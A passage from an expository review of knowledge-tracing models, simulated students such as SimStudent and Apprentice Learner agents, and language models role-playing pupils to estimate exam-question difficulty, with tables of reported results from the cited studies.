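A flaw in the tests also inflated some of the neural models' results. Many exercises require several skills, and researchers often turned each of these exercises into consecutive entries, one per skill, all with the same right-or-wrong label. When a model predicted the second entry, it had already seen the label of the first. *pyKT* (2022), a benchmarking library, compares accuracy with and without this leak. The table gives accuracy without it, followed by the number of points the leak had added:

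| Model | ASSISTments 2009 | Algebra 2005 | Bridge to Algebra 2006 | NeurIPS 2020 challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 71.8% (+5.1) | 78.8% (+8.2) | 85.5% (+0.1) | 70.3% (+0.4) |
| SAKT | 70.2% (+3.9) | 77.3% (+9.0) | 84.6% (+0.0) | 68.8% (+0.1) |
| SAINT | 68.9% (+4.0) | 75.4% (+10.3) | 84.1% (+0.0) | 71.8% (+0.3) |
| AKT | 73.2% (+5.0) | 79.4% (+8.3) | 85.9% (+0.0) | 73.2% (+0.4) |

On Algebra 2005, the leak raised scores by at least twice the gap between the best and worst of the four models, and on ASSISTments 2009 it raised them by about as much as the gap. BKT couldn't have benefited from the leak because it doesn't share information between skills, so comparisons on those datasets would have made the neural models look better than they were. Without the leak, AKT beats DKT by 0.3 to 2.9 points, but SAKT does worse than DKT on every dataset and SAINT does worse on three. Attention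 alone therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions. *Addressing Label Leakage in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2024) proposes replacing the leaked labels with a neutral mask. It also corrects for differences in the length of the answer histories that models received, which had made comparisons unfair too.

The newest tracers use language models, which can read the text of a question. Many older tracers identify a question only by its number, so they have little basis for predicting answers to one that nobody has attempted, such as a newly generated exercise. *StudentSim* (2026) cites work in which representations of question text improved predictions for new questions, and another study in which a tracer that read tutoring dialogues outperformed classical ones, especially when data were scarce. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) supplies a dataset for such models, with the question text, each student's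 actual answers and their use of hints. The model's task is to predict either whether the next answer will be right or exactly what it will be.

Specialized tracers still seem to have the advantage where records are plentiful. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several language models and found that the tracers predicted students' answers more accurately, faster and at lower cost. Three of the four researchers work at Eedi, a learning platform. The comparison was for a specific educational domain, so it doesn't settle which approach is better for unfamiliar material.

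### Scoring a lesson by its expected effect

One could score a machine-made lesson or puzzle set by how much a tracer expects it to raise a student's mastery. In the worked example, the student has a 41% chance of ending at 0.69 and a 59% chance of ending at 0.15. The average is 0.37, which is also what the learning step alone gives: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1. The evidence from the answers cancels out on average, and only the assumed learning remains. For n exercises on one skill, in a version of BKT without forgetting:

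**expected rise in mastery = (1 − L)[1 − (1 − T)ⁿ]**

Five exercises would raise mastery by 0.29, from 0.30 to 0.59. Multiplying this gain by 1 − S − G, which is 0.7 here, gives the gain in predicted accuracy on new questions. Predicted accuracy rises by 20 points, from 41% to 61%.

Apart from the skill and the number of exercises, nothing in this formula describes the lesson. Two puzzle sets with five exercises each on the same skill would get the same score, even if one were much better written. To distinguish them, each set needs its own learning rate. The method therefore requires:

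- **A mapping from artifacts to skills.** Someone, or some program, must identify which skills a lesson exercises.
- **Records from learners who met similar material.** Without them, there is no basis for the lesson's learning rate.

Chess puzzles about forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, could meet both requirements, because forks are a standard theme and chess sites record millions of attempts at puzzles. An unfamiliar strategic idea from AlphaZero meets neither. Some tracers can infer skills from students' answers, but they still need records of those answers. A language model could estimate the learning rate from the text of a lesson, but someone would still have to test the estimate on people.

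DKT has no explicit mastery estimate or learning rate. To score a lesson with it, one would sample plausible answers to the exercises and compare the network's predictions on a fixed set of other questions before and after feeding those answers in. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2022) similarly describes a program that picks the exercises that DKT predicts will lead to the highest average chance of a correct answer next.

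### From predicting answers to predicting learning

Researchers mostly judge tracers by how well they predict the next answer. Using that as a reason to trust a tracer's score for a lesson involves an argument like this:

1. The tracer predicts students' next answers well.
2. It must therefore have a good estimate of what they know.
3. When that estimate rises after an exercise, the exercise has taught them something.
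4. A new lesson on the same skill will have the same effect.

A model can predict answers well without representing learning. Suppose nobody in a class is learning, and half the students always answer 90% of questions correctly while the other half always answer 30% correctly. A model that identifies which half a student belongs to will be right 80% of the time if it predicts correct answers for the first half and wrong answers for the second.

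**Different parameters, same predictions.** Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, showed that BKT models with very different parameters can predict the same average performance. The first four rows below are their examples, and the rest follow from BKT's equations:

| | "Knowledge" | "Guess" | "Reading Tutor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Learning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
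| Guess | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Slip | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy at the start | 53.2% | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| Accuracy after ten exercises | 80.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Mastery after ten exercises | 85% | 78% | 65% |
| Rise in mastery | 29 points | 42 points | 64 points |
| Chance of a second correct answer after a first | 95% | 74% | 58% |

The same ten exercises raise mastery by 29, 42 or 64 points, depending on which parameters the fitting software returns. Beck and Chang report that reaching 95% mastery takes 24 exercises in the first model and 32 in the third. (The parameters in the table give 21 and 29, which also differ by eight.) Predicted accuracy rises by about 27 points in all three models, so a score based on accuracy avoids this particular ambiguity.

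Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, replied that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions, meaning that enough data would single out one set of parameters. The three models predict the same class average but different results for individual students, as the last row of the table shows. Under the "knowledge" model, nobody guesses correctly, so a student who gets one answer right must know the skill and will probably get the next right too. Sequences of answers can therefore distinguish models that predict the same average performance.

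In practice, the best-fitting parameters may still make no sense. Doroudi and Brunskill call this semantic model degeneracy, and they produced it by fitting BKT to simulated students who did not learn the way BKT assumes.

Beck and Chang's own data show how little predictive accuracy can reveal about this. They fitted BKT to records from 360 children using a reading tutor, with each of 3,532 words as a separate skill. They compared ordinary fitting with a version that used priors, which are assumptions about which parameter values are plausible. The priors raised AUC on new students only from 0.614 to 0.620, but they greatly changed the estimates of how much practice a child needs to master a word:

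| Word | Without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| bought | 302 | 24 |
| Rome | 5,306 | 16 |
| twist | 22,313 | 15 |

Two models that predict answers almost equally well would lead to completely different choices of reading lesson. The model with priors is more believable, partly because its estimates of initial knowledge better match how common each word is in English. But Beck and Chang chose the priors with plausible learning rates in mind, so the model's plausible learning curves are not independent evidence that it is right.

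Another remedy is to rule out parameters that contradict their meanings. *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, by Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, requires that a student who knows a skill be at least as likely to answer correctly as one who doesn't, so 1 − S ≥ G. It also requires initial knowledge to exceed (1 − G)T / (1 − S − G). Below that level, the estimate rises after a wrong answer because the learning step raises it more than the wrong answer lowers it. In the earlier worked example, the threshold is 0.11. These constraints remove some absurd models but don't identify the right one. They exclude Beck and Chang's "Reading Tutor" parameters but allow the "guess" set, and they would also allow the "knowledge" set if its guess rate were 0.01 instead of zero.

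**Estimates that fall after a correct answer.** Neural tracers have a similar problem. Scruggs, Baker and McLaren note in *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) that the original DKT's predictions fluctuated and sometimes fell after a correct answer. If solving a puzzle lowered the predicted accuracy on its skill from 70% to 65%, a scoring system would treat the puzzle as harmful. In 2018, Yeung and Yeung addressed this by changing the network's training to make its predictions less erratic. This makes the scores more coherent but, as with Maia-2's smoother predictions across ratings, doesn't show that they match how real students learn.

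**Checking against a later test.** A better check is whether a tracer's estimates predict results on a separate test. Corbett and Anderson tried this with 25 students on a Lisp course. After they refitted the parameters, predicted and actual accuracy correlated at 0.90 across the exercise steps. But the final mastery estimates didn't reliably correlate with scores on a later quiz. The tutor had kept everyone practising until their estimates reached 0.95, so the estimates varied too little to show much of a relationship with the scores.

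But students who had needed more exercises did worse on the quiz (r = −0.44), which shouldn't have happened if the estimates had been right. Corbett and Anderson suggest several reasons, including study habits and the different programming environment in the quiz. Another is that the tutor used the same learning rates for everyone, so it may have overestimated what slower students knew. *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019) shows that BKT can treat groups of students inequitably when its assumptions about learning are wrong.

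Scruggs and colleagues ran a larger check with 598 sixth-grade students in the United States, who worked through 36 or 48 problems on decimals and then took a 43-question test. The researchers used each tracer's final estimate of a student's knowledge, where it had one, and also tried averaging its predicted chance of success over all the problems the student had attempted. PFA, or Performance Factors Analysis, is a simple model that predicts answers from counts of past successes and failures. DKVMN is a neural tracer with a separate memory for skills it discovers. The correlations with test scores were:

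| Estimate | Ordering decimals | Number line | Sequences | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT, final | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| BKT, averaged | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| PFA, final | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| PFA, averaged | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| DKT, averaged | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| DKVMN, averaged | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

The neural models did well, but so did PFA once the researchers averaged its predictions. Much of the improvement over BKT's final estimates therefore comes from averaging.

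These correlations also measure how well the models rank students by what they know, not by how much they have learned. A student who goes from 85% to 90% will have a higher average and a higher test score than one who goes from 40% to 80%, even though the second student learned far more. Validating a learnability score would also require testing students before the lessons.

Even correct estimates of what students know wouldn't show what taught them, because the records also reflect how exercises were assigned. Suppose a tutor gives a puzzle set only to struggling students, and it raises their accuracy from 40% to 50% while everyone else stays at 80%. Comparing students' final accuracy would then make the puzzles look harmful, because those who did them scored lower than those who didn't.

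A tracer can correct for this if the tutor's choice depended only on earlier answers in the record, and if some students with similar answers didn't get the puzzles. A human teacher may also base the choice on things that aren't in the record, such as how confused a pupil looks. If a tutor follows a strict rule, such as giving more exercises to everyone below 0.95, all similar students get them, so there is no one to compare. Corbett and Anderson's students needed between 1 and 49 extra exercises, so data on the later exercises came only from those who learned slowly.

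Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, show that forgetting rates estimated from ordinary classroom records can be misleading. Their model describes learning, forgetting and transfer between topics as continuous processes. On real data, its estimated forgetting rates correlated at 0.83 with the difficulty of the topics. This correlation isn't good evidence about memory, because it survived when they scrambled the order of the answers, which should have destroyed any evidence of forgetting. Removing the real timestamps made no difference, and BKT produced a similar correlation.

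The model's forgetting rate ends up reflecting how hard a topic is, whether or not anyone forgot anything, because mastery in the model settles at a / (a + f) under steady practice, where a is the rate of learning and f the rate of forgetting. If a is 0.3, the model can fit a topic with 75% mastery by setting f to 0.1 and one with 50% mastery by setting f to 0.3.

By contrast, Kostanian and Beklaryan recovered the true parameters of simulated students almost exactly when they used designed practice schedules. The schedules included rest periods and stretches in which students practised one topic alone, at varying intensity. Their proof assumes that one can observe mastery continuously, so it doesn't guarantee the same success with right and wrong answers from real people. It still suggests that more data of the usual kind won't solve the problem.

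Randomizing the order of exercises would deal with the tutor's choices more directly, because a student's ability would no longer determine which exercises came first. Randomizing who gets which lesson would likewise prevent ability from determining the groups when lessons are compared. Researchers can then fit a separate learning rate to each group. Pradhan and colleagues make this kind of comparison using data from a controlled study of visual cues in teaching materials. They also describe an analysis of arithmetic exercises with different colours and spacing. In that analysis, some versions improved immediate performance and others improved long-term learning, so a tracer judged only on the next answer might favour the wrong version for long-term learning.

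A learning rate from one lesson may not apply to another, even if both seem to teach the same skill. In Corbett and Anderson's Lisp course, early exercises used simple lists, which students could handle with their everyday understanding of lists. Later exercises used lists inside other lists, for which that understanding was not enough. A tracer that treated both as the same skill would have counted success on the early exercises as progress towards the later ones. Corbett and Anderson gave the two cases separate rules, but they knew to do this only because an earlier group of students had worked through the course.

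## Simulated students that acquire skills step by step

A *simulated student* is a program that imitates a student's answers, errors or learning. If it learned as people do, it could work through a new lesson before any person tried it, and it would have the same trouble with nested lists as Corbett and Anderson's students. In 1994 VanLehn, Ohlsson and Nason described three uses for such programs. Teachers could practise by tutoring them, pupils could learn with them as partners, and designers could test lessons on them.

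Of the uses of simulated students, testing lessons is the closest to scoring artifacts and demands the most accuracy. *Methods for Evaluating Simulated Learners* (Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues, 2015) describes software in which pupils learn to solve equations by teaching a program called SimStudent. Explaining a step could help a pupil even if SimStudent didn't learn the way people do. But if a lesson works on a program that learns differently from people, that is weak evidence that it will work on a class. VanLehn had already proposed using learning programs to test draft lessons in *Two pseudo-students* (1991). He argued that designers tried out drafts too rarely, partly because they had to settle every small detail before a pupil could use one.

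### Memory and rules in ACT-R

ACT-R, the psychologist John Anderson's theory of cognition, divides knowledge into two kinds. *Declarative* knowledge consists of facts, such as 3 × 4 = 12. *Production rules* are if-then instructions, such as "if the equation has the form ax = b, divide both sides by a". Solving an equation takes both, because a student uses the rule to choose the operation and facts to work out the result.

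Each fact has an activation, A, which rises with use and falls with time:

**A = ln(Σ t^−d)**

Here t is the time since each past use, d is the rate of decay (often set to 0.5), and the sum runs over all past uses. The chance of retrieving the fact is

**P(retrieval) = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − A)/s))**

where τ is a threshold and s is the amount of noise. This is the same logistic curve that relates skill to difficulty, with activation as the skill and the threshold as the difficulty.

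Suppose a pupil used a fact 1, 4 and 9 time units ago. With d = 0.5, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.33 = 1.83, so the activation is 0.61. If the pupil doesn't use the fact again, it declines as follows (with τ = 0 and s = 0.5):

| Further delay | Time since each use | Activation | Chance of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 4, 9 | 0.61 | 77% |
| 7 | 8, 11, 16 | −0.10 | 45% |
| 16 | 17, 20, 25 | −0.41 | 31% |

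A later version of the formula also explains why the effects of spaced practice last longer. It gives each use its own decay rate, d = c × e^m + α, where m is the fact's activation at the time of that use and c and α are constants. With c = 0.2 and α = 0.3, practising the fact immediately, at an activation of 0.61, gives a decay rate of 0.67. Waiting until the activation drops to −0.41 gives a rate of 0.43. Twenty time units after it occurs, the delayed use contributes about twice as much to the sum as the immediate one would at the same age.

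Researchers tested this account of memory directly by using an extension of it to work out an optimized practice schedule. Simulated learners remembered better with this schedule than with an evenly spaced one. When the researchers then ran the same experiment with people, they found the same advantage. In 2015, Koedinger and colleagues knew of no other study in which researchers had used a simulated learner to predict which instruction would work better and then confirmed the prediction in a randomized experiment with real students.

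Memorizing facts is a relatively simple kind of learning, though. Many ACT-R models of more complex skills start with hand-written rules that already solve the task, and practice only makes the models faster. Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* that nobody would say a pupil who made no errors before a lesson had learned the skill from it. Testing whether a lesson teaches a skill therefore requires a program that starts without that skill.

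### SimStudent solves an equation

SimStudent starts without rules for the task and builds them from demonstrations and feedback. Koedinger and colleagues illustrate this with the equation 2x = 8. SimStudent has no rule that applies, so it requests a demonstration. A human tutor clicks on the cells containing 2x and 8 to mark them as relevant, enters "divide 2" as the next step, and gives the skill a name. Three learning mechanisms then build a production rule:

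- **How to act.** The program searches for a combination of functions it already has that would produce "divide 2". It finds one that takes the first integer on the left, ignores its sign, and attaches it to the word "divide".
- **Where to look.** It records a path to the relevant cells in the first row of the worksheet. If the tutor later demonstrates the same skill in the second row, it extends the path to cover any row.
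- **When to act.** It compares correct and incorrect uses of the rule and looks for conditions that separate them.

Suppose the next equation is x + 5 = 8. The first integer on the left is 5, so the new rule might produce "divide 5". The tutor marks this wrong, and such feedback eventually limits the rule to equations with a coefficient on one side. SimStudent can then divide by 3 in 3x = 12 without another demonstration.

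### The Apprentice Learner architecture

The Apprentice Learner architecture generalizes SimStudent's design into a framework whose learning mechanisms researchers can replace one at a time. One simulated student, or agent, might learn when to use a rule with a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. Another might use Trestle, a model of how people gradually form concepts from examples. In *The Apprentice Learner Architecture*, MacLellan, Harpstead and colleagues (2016) proposed testing such theories of learning with data from tutoring software. If agents' errors are more humanlike with one mechanism than with another, that is evidence for the first mechanism.

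Weitekamp and colleagues tested how much the separation into how, where and when contributes to fast learning. They trained several programs on two arithmetic tutors and counted the problems each needed before its average error fell below 10%:

| Learner | Fraction arithmetic | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Deep reinforcement learning, with demonstrations | 11,315 | 9,496 |
| Decision tree alone, with demonstrations | 1,944 | 7,816 |
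| How-learning, plus one mechanism for where and when | 17 | 270 |
| Separate how, where and when mechanisms | 20 | 19 |
| People | about 9–14 | no data |

Separating "where" from "when" made no real difference for fractions, but it greatly reduced the practice needed for addition. Addition repeats the same skill in every column, and a separate "where" mechanism lets a rule learned in one column apply in the next.

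The agents with how-learning also had a head start because the researchers gave them the functions each task required, such as adding and multiplying. In the addition task, each demonstration identified the numbers it had used. The reinforcement learner, by contrast, had to choose from 2,702 possible entries in the fractions tutor. Weitekamp and colleagues reply that in similar experiments, reinforcement learners with ready-made operations still needed thousands of attempts. For scoring artifacts, the difference in learning speed matters more than its cause, because a simulated student that needs ten thousand problems would learn almost nothing from a ten-example lesson, however good the lesson was.

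### Skills that experts overlooked

Knowledge tracing requires someone to decide which skills each exercise uses. SimStudent can produce this mapping by learning the task, since each production rule it acquires is a candidate skill. Koedinger and colleagues report a comparison of its mappings with ones written by experts, in four subjects for which records of real students existed. They fitted the same kind of statistical learning curve with each mapping and measured the error in predicting students' answers that the fit hadn't used:

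| Subject | Skills, experts | Skills, SimStudent | Error, experts | Error, SimStudent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 12 | 21 | 0.4024 | 0.3999 |
| Chemistry calculations | 44 | 46 | 0.3501 | 0.3488 |
| Fraction addition | 8 | 6 | 0.3232 | 0.3343 |
| Choosing "a" or "the" | 19 | 22 | 0.4044 | 0.4033 |

SimStudent's mapping predicted slightly better in three of the four subjects. In fraction addition, where it missed an important distinction, it predicted worse, and this loss was more than twice the three gains combined.

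The best evidence for the method is that SimStudent separated two skills that experts had treated as one. It learned one rule for equations like 3x = 12 and another for equations like −x = 12, which have no visible number to divide by. Real students made far more errors on the second kind. The statistical model identified the harder kind from the students' answers, however; SimStudent didn't predict it.

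### The errors that people make

Some of SimStudent's mistakes resemble those of beginners. A pupil who is shown that "subtract 5" is a good step for 3x + 5 = 7 may notice only the number 5 and miss the plus sign. The pupil may then subtract 2 in 4x − 2 = 5, which is a common error. Koedinger and colleagues describe a study in which several copies of SimStudent worked through an algebra tutor that real pupils had used. Copies with only general prior knowledge, such as how to find a number, learned more slowly than copies with specific knowledge of algebra, but predicted pupils' errors much better. The copies with specific knowledge almost never made the errors that were common among pupils.

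Weitekamp, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Differential Error Types between Human and Simulated Learners*, made a more detailed comparison, using records from 117 students of fraction arithmetic. They first gave each Apprentice Learner agent enough practice to match its student's estimated starting knowledge. They then divided errors into asking for a hint, entering a wrong value, and doing a step at the wrong point in the problem:

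| | Students | Agents with Trestle | Agents with a decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint requests, as a share of errors in the first five attempts at a skill | 5% | 26% | 8% |
| Wrong values for each misplaced step | 1.7 | about 1.1 | about 1.1 |
| Learning rate relative to students | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The differences show what the agents lack. People guess when they don't know what to do, while an agent without a suitable rule requests a demonstration. People also make arithmetic slips, but the agents' built-in arithmetic is always correct. And the agents never forget, which is probably one reason they learn faster than people.

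The two studies give different impressions of how fast the agents learn. In one, after the starting points were matched, agents improved about twice as fast as students with each attempt at a skill. In the 2025 comparison, people needed fewer problems than agents to get below 10% error, and agents outperformed people only after that. The 2025 figure for people is an estimate, because the researchers shifted the human learning curve by six problems to allow for earlier practice.

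Simulated students can also make mistakes that people don't. In *Toward a reflective SimStudent*, MacLellan, Matsuda and Koedinger acknowledge that general-purpose machine learning sometimes leads simulated students to generalize in ways that the people they model never do. A lesson that would work well for people might get a low score because it triggers one of these mistakes.

### Predicting the best order of practice

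Predicting which of two lessons will teach people more is a better test of a simulated student. *Model Human Learners* (MacLellan, 2025) applied Apprentice Learner agents to an experiment in which 79 students had each solved 24 fraction additions and 24 multiplications. Some students received the problems in *blocks* of one type, and others received them *interleaved*, in random order. Everyone then took an eight-problem test without hints or feedback.

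MacLellan gave each agent the same sequence of problems as one of the students, but did not fit the agents to the students' answers. After removing corrupted records, he compared 78 agents with 78 students in practice and 71 on the test. The table gives odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A ratio above 1 favours interleaving. The last column shows the chance of success that his statistical model implies for a typical learner on the hardest test problems, which were additions with different denominators:

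| | Odds ratio in practice | Odds ratio on the test | Hardest test problems, blocked → interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.50 | 2.35 | 59% → 77% |
| Agents | 0.40 | 7.75 | 11% → 48% |

Interleaving made both groups do worse during practice but better on the test. Judging the two sequences by performance during practice would therefore have led to the wrong choice, whereas using the agents led to the right one. This is an advantage over a snapshot model.

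The agents did much worse at predicting the size of the benefit. On the hardest problems, interleaving improved the agents' performance by 37 percentage points and students' by 18. The agents also began with no knowledge of fractions and failed every first problem, while students failed 54% of first problems. Scores from such agents might therefore rank two lessons correctly while greatly exaggerating the difference between them.

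MacLellan's second test used 202 people recruited online, who had to discover the rule behind a set of arithmetic puzzles. In one version of the puzzles, only the correct rule gave a whole number. The original researchers, Lee, Betts and Anderson, found that people made fewer errors on this version and suggested that whole numbers made the correct rule easier to calculate. MacLellan found that the agents also did better on it, although they handle fractions as easily as whole numbers. The effect therefore doesn't require easier calculation, though easier calculation may still contribute to it in people.

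These results are encouraging, but both human experiments had finished years earlier, so the predictions were not blind. Researchers had also already compared Apprentice Learner agents with people on blocked and interleaved fraction problems. The two studies tested only three directions of effect (practice and test in the first, accuracy in the second), and random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Even so, many simulated students are checked less than this. Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla (2025), in *Simulating Students with Large Language Models*, cite a review of work from 2010 to 2019 in which almost half of the studies of simulated learners had no formal validation.

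### Adding forgetting

In *Content Matters*, Rachatasumrit, Carvalho and colleagues replaced the agents' perfect memory with a version of ACT-R's memory. Each successful use of a production rule raised its activation, and an agent could fail to retrieve a rule it had learned.

They compared the agents with 95 people who had studied the areas of four shapes. Some had learned facts (the formula for a triangle's area) and others had learned skills (finding the area of a given triangle). Within each group, some saw one worked example followed by three practice questions, while others alternated between examples and practice. People who learned facts benefited more from extra practice, and people who learned skills benefited more from extra examples. The researchers matched 95 agents to the participants' starting scores and measured the average gain from a 16-question test before training to another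 after it:

| | Facts: mostly practice | Facts: more examples | Skills: mostly practice | Skills: more examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that forget | 15.6 points | 12.7 points | 15.8 points | 19.9 points |
| Agents that don't | 20.0 points | 21.6 points | 24.4 points | 26.1 points |

Only the agents that forgot reproduced the human pattern. In agents that did not forget, practice could not strengthen memory, so extra examples worked better than practice for facts as well. Forgetting also helped agents discard wrong rules, which they had usually learned before the right ones.

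Adding forgetting, a well-established mechanism, both slowed the simulated students' learning and corrected a prediction about teaching. This is a good reply to the objection that simulated students learn unrealistically well. But the researchers chose the memory settings by manual search, so the agreement needs checking on other material. The paper also reports a negative F statistic for the agents without forgetting, which is impossible, so its significance tests need checking too.

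### Finding a missing prerequisite

A simulated student can show why a lesson fails. Suppose an agent can add but can't multiply, and a lesson demonstrates that 1/2 + 1/3 needs a denominator of 6. The agent might explain the 6 as 3 + 3. For 1/4 + 1/5, it would then produce 5 + 5 = 10 instead of 20. If giving the agent multiplication fixes the problem, the lesson has a missing prerequisite. An agent that can't tell whether two numbers are equal could learn how to convert fractions but would struggle to learn when to convert them. A knowledge tracer might record the same run of wrong answers in both cases.

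The diagnosis is only as accurate as the list of what the agent already knows, which someone has to write. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes these models' interpretability as a strength, but says they need a lot of manual structure and scale poorly to open-ended subjects. Fractions need only a few operations, but an agent learning from an AlphaZero game might need to recognize weak squares, exposed kings and long-term pressure, and there is no agreed list of what a club player can see. Apprentice Learner agents also depend on a tutor that can mark each step right or wrong, which a recorded game doesn't provide.

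One reply is to let the program learn some of this background. Li, Matsuda and colleagues (2015) extended SimStudent so that it could learn from examples how equations break down into expressions, terms and coefficients. This reduces the manual work, but the program still needs a set of basic functions. Another reply is to estimate what learners already know and train agents to that level, as Weitekamp and colleagues did in 2020. MacLellan concedes that this requires human data, which limits its use for new lessons. It might be enough to test a small group on the likely prerequisites, without having anyone study the artifact itself.

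### Combinations with language models

Language models could supply the broad background knowledge that hand-built agents lack, and several recent systems give them some of the structure of older simulated students. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues describe Agent4Edu (2025), which gives a language model a student profile and an explicit memory. The memory stores observations, moves reinforced ones to longer-term storage, and prompts a correction when the simulated student departs from the real student's record. Liu, Yin and colleagues also use memory in *The Imperfect Learner* to simulate knowledge that builds up over many lessons, rather than a single learning experience.

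Adding a memory to a language model doesn't ensure that its behaviour changes as a person's would. People's errors typically follow the *power law of practice*, falling quickly at first and then more slowly. For example, an error rate might fall from 40% on the first attempt to 20% on the fourth and 10% on the sixteenth. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) cites evidence that it is hard to make simulated students based on language models follow this law. Weitekamp and colleagues (2025) object that many of these "simulated learners" generate responses without learning anything.

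A closer combination would let a language model suggest the background functions while separate mechanisms handled how-, where- and when-learning. Apprentice Learner researchers have done part of this by using natural-language hints to narrow the search for how a demonstrated step works. It would be difficult to stop the language model from suggesting functions that the simulated pupil shouldn't have. If it gave multiplication to an agent representing a pupil who hadn't learned it, the agent would pass the fractions lesson and nobody would notice the missing prerequisite.

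## Language models as simulated students

A simpler approach is to have a language model play the pupil itself. The model can then attempt a question that nobody has answered before, without anyone listing the functions a pupil should start with. Researchers have mostly used such simulated students to predict the difficulty of exam questions, because the usual method, trying each new question on real students, can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Take Out Your Calculators*).

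There are four main ways to turn the text of a question into a difficulty estimate:

- **Asking directly.** The model reads the question and estimates how difficult it is, or what percentage of students would get it right.
- **Role-playing a class.** The model answers the question many times, as students of different abilities. The difficulty comes from the share of right answers, or from an item response model fitted to them.
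- **Supplying past answers.** The prompt includes a real student's earlier questions and answers, and the model predicts how that student would answer the new question. Repeating this for many students gives a simulated class.
- **Fine-tuning.** Researchers train the model further on real students' answers before using it to simulate a class.

### A role-played mathematics class

Acquaye and colleagues compared direct questions with role-play on 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government test given to a sample of pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12 from across the country. NAEP publishes the percentage of pupils who answered each question correctly.

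When the researchers simply asked ten open-weight models for this percentage, the answers barely correlated with the real figures (−0.14 to 0.14). The correlation for GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, was no higher than 0.15.

The researchers prompted the model to role-play a pupil, gave it a school grade and one of NAEP's four achievement levels and its description, and told it to forget that it was an AI. Each simulated class had 300 pupils: 75 Below Basic, 105 Basic, 75 Proficient and 45 Advanced. The researchers marked every answer, calculated the percentage correct for each question, and fitted a Rasch model with one ability per level and one difficulty per question.

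Suppose the four abilities are −2, −1, 1 and 2. By the logistic curve, a question of difficulty 0 would have success rates of 12%, 27%, 73% and 88% at the four levels, and 44% for the whole class. For a question of difficulty 1, the whole-class rate would be 29%. Fitting the model estimates the difficulties from the percentages. If every simulated pupil answers every question, the estimated difficulties put the questions in the same order as the raw percentages, so the Rasch model changes the scale but doesn't improve the ranking.

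The table shows how well the simulated percentages correlated with the real ones. Gemma, Llama and Qwen are families of models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, and the number before "B" gives the parameters in billions:

| Model | Questions it answers correctly without a role | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8B | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
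| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Average of all ten models | – | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Average of three Gemma models | – | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The last row is the paper's main result. Its correlations may be slightly too high because it uses the three Gemma models, which performed best on these same questions. Averaging all ten models avoided this selection and still gave correlations above 0.7.

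Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models with weaker mathematics often make better simulated pupils. This makes sense, because if a model gets two questions right in every role, its answers don't distinguish a question that 80% of real pupils solve from one that only 40% solve. But weaker mathematics isn't enough, since Llama-3-8B made many more mistakes than Qwen3-4B and its predictions were still worse. Within the Gemma-2 family, the more accurate 27B model matched the 9B model at grade 4 and beat it at grade 12 (0.78 to 0.74). The choice of model family seems to matter at least as much as mathematical ability.

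Small changes to the prompt also affected the results. Giving the pupils in a class of 50 varied first names raised Gemma-2-9B's correlations from 0.62, 0.57 and 0.67 to 0.72, 0.66 and 0.74. This helped at least as much as enlarging the class to 300. The researchers don't know why the names helped. They may have made the answers more varied, or they may have triggered stereotypes about race and gender, which would be a troubling reason for the improvement.

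The method did much worse on 150 questions from Eedi, a British learning platform, where the correlation was 0.31. It still slightly outperformed a model trained to predict difficulty from the text, which reached 0.28.

The simulated pupils also made different mistakes from real ones. On the NAEP questions, their most common wrong answer matched that of real pupils only 31–47% of the time, depending on the model. The paper puts chance at 25% for four-option questions, but only three of the options are wrong, so a random wrong answer would match about a third of the time. Simulated pupils like these might identify a hard puzzle without showing what people would misunderstand about it.

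Correlation also ignores the overall level of scores. If a simulated class scores 90%, 80% and 70% on three questions where real pupils score 60%, 50% and 40%, the correlation is a perfect 1. Such a simulation is good enough for choosing the easiest question, but not for deciding whether that question is easy enough for a particular class.

### Learning from real students' answers

Showing the model what real students have done can make the simulation more specific. In *Simulating Student Interactions for Virtual Pretesting with In-Context Learning*, Thuy, Benedetto and colleagues (2026) added earlier questions and answers to the prompt. Some models couldn't use them, but combining several models reduced the error in the difficulty estimates by up to 30%. The researchers still describe the match with real students as limited.

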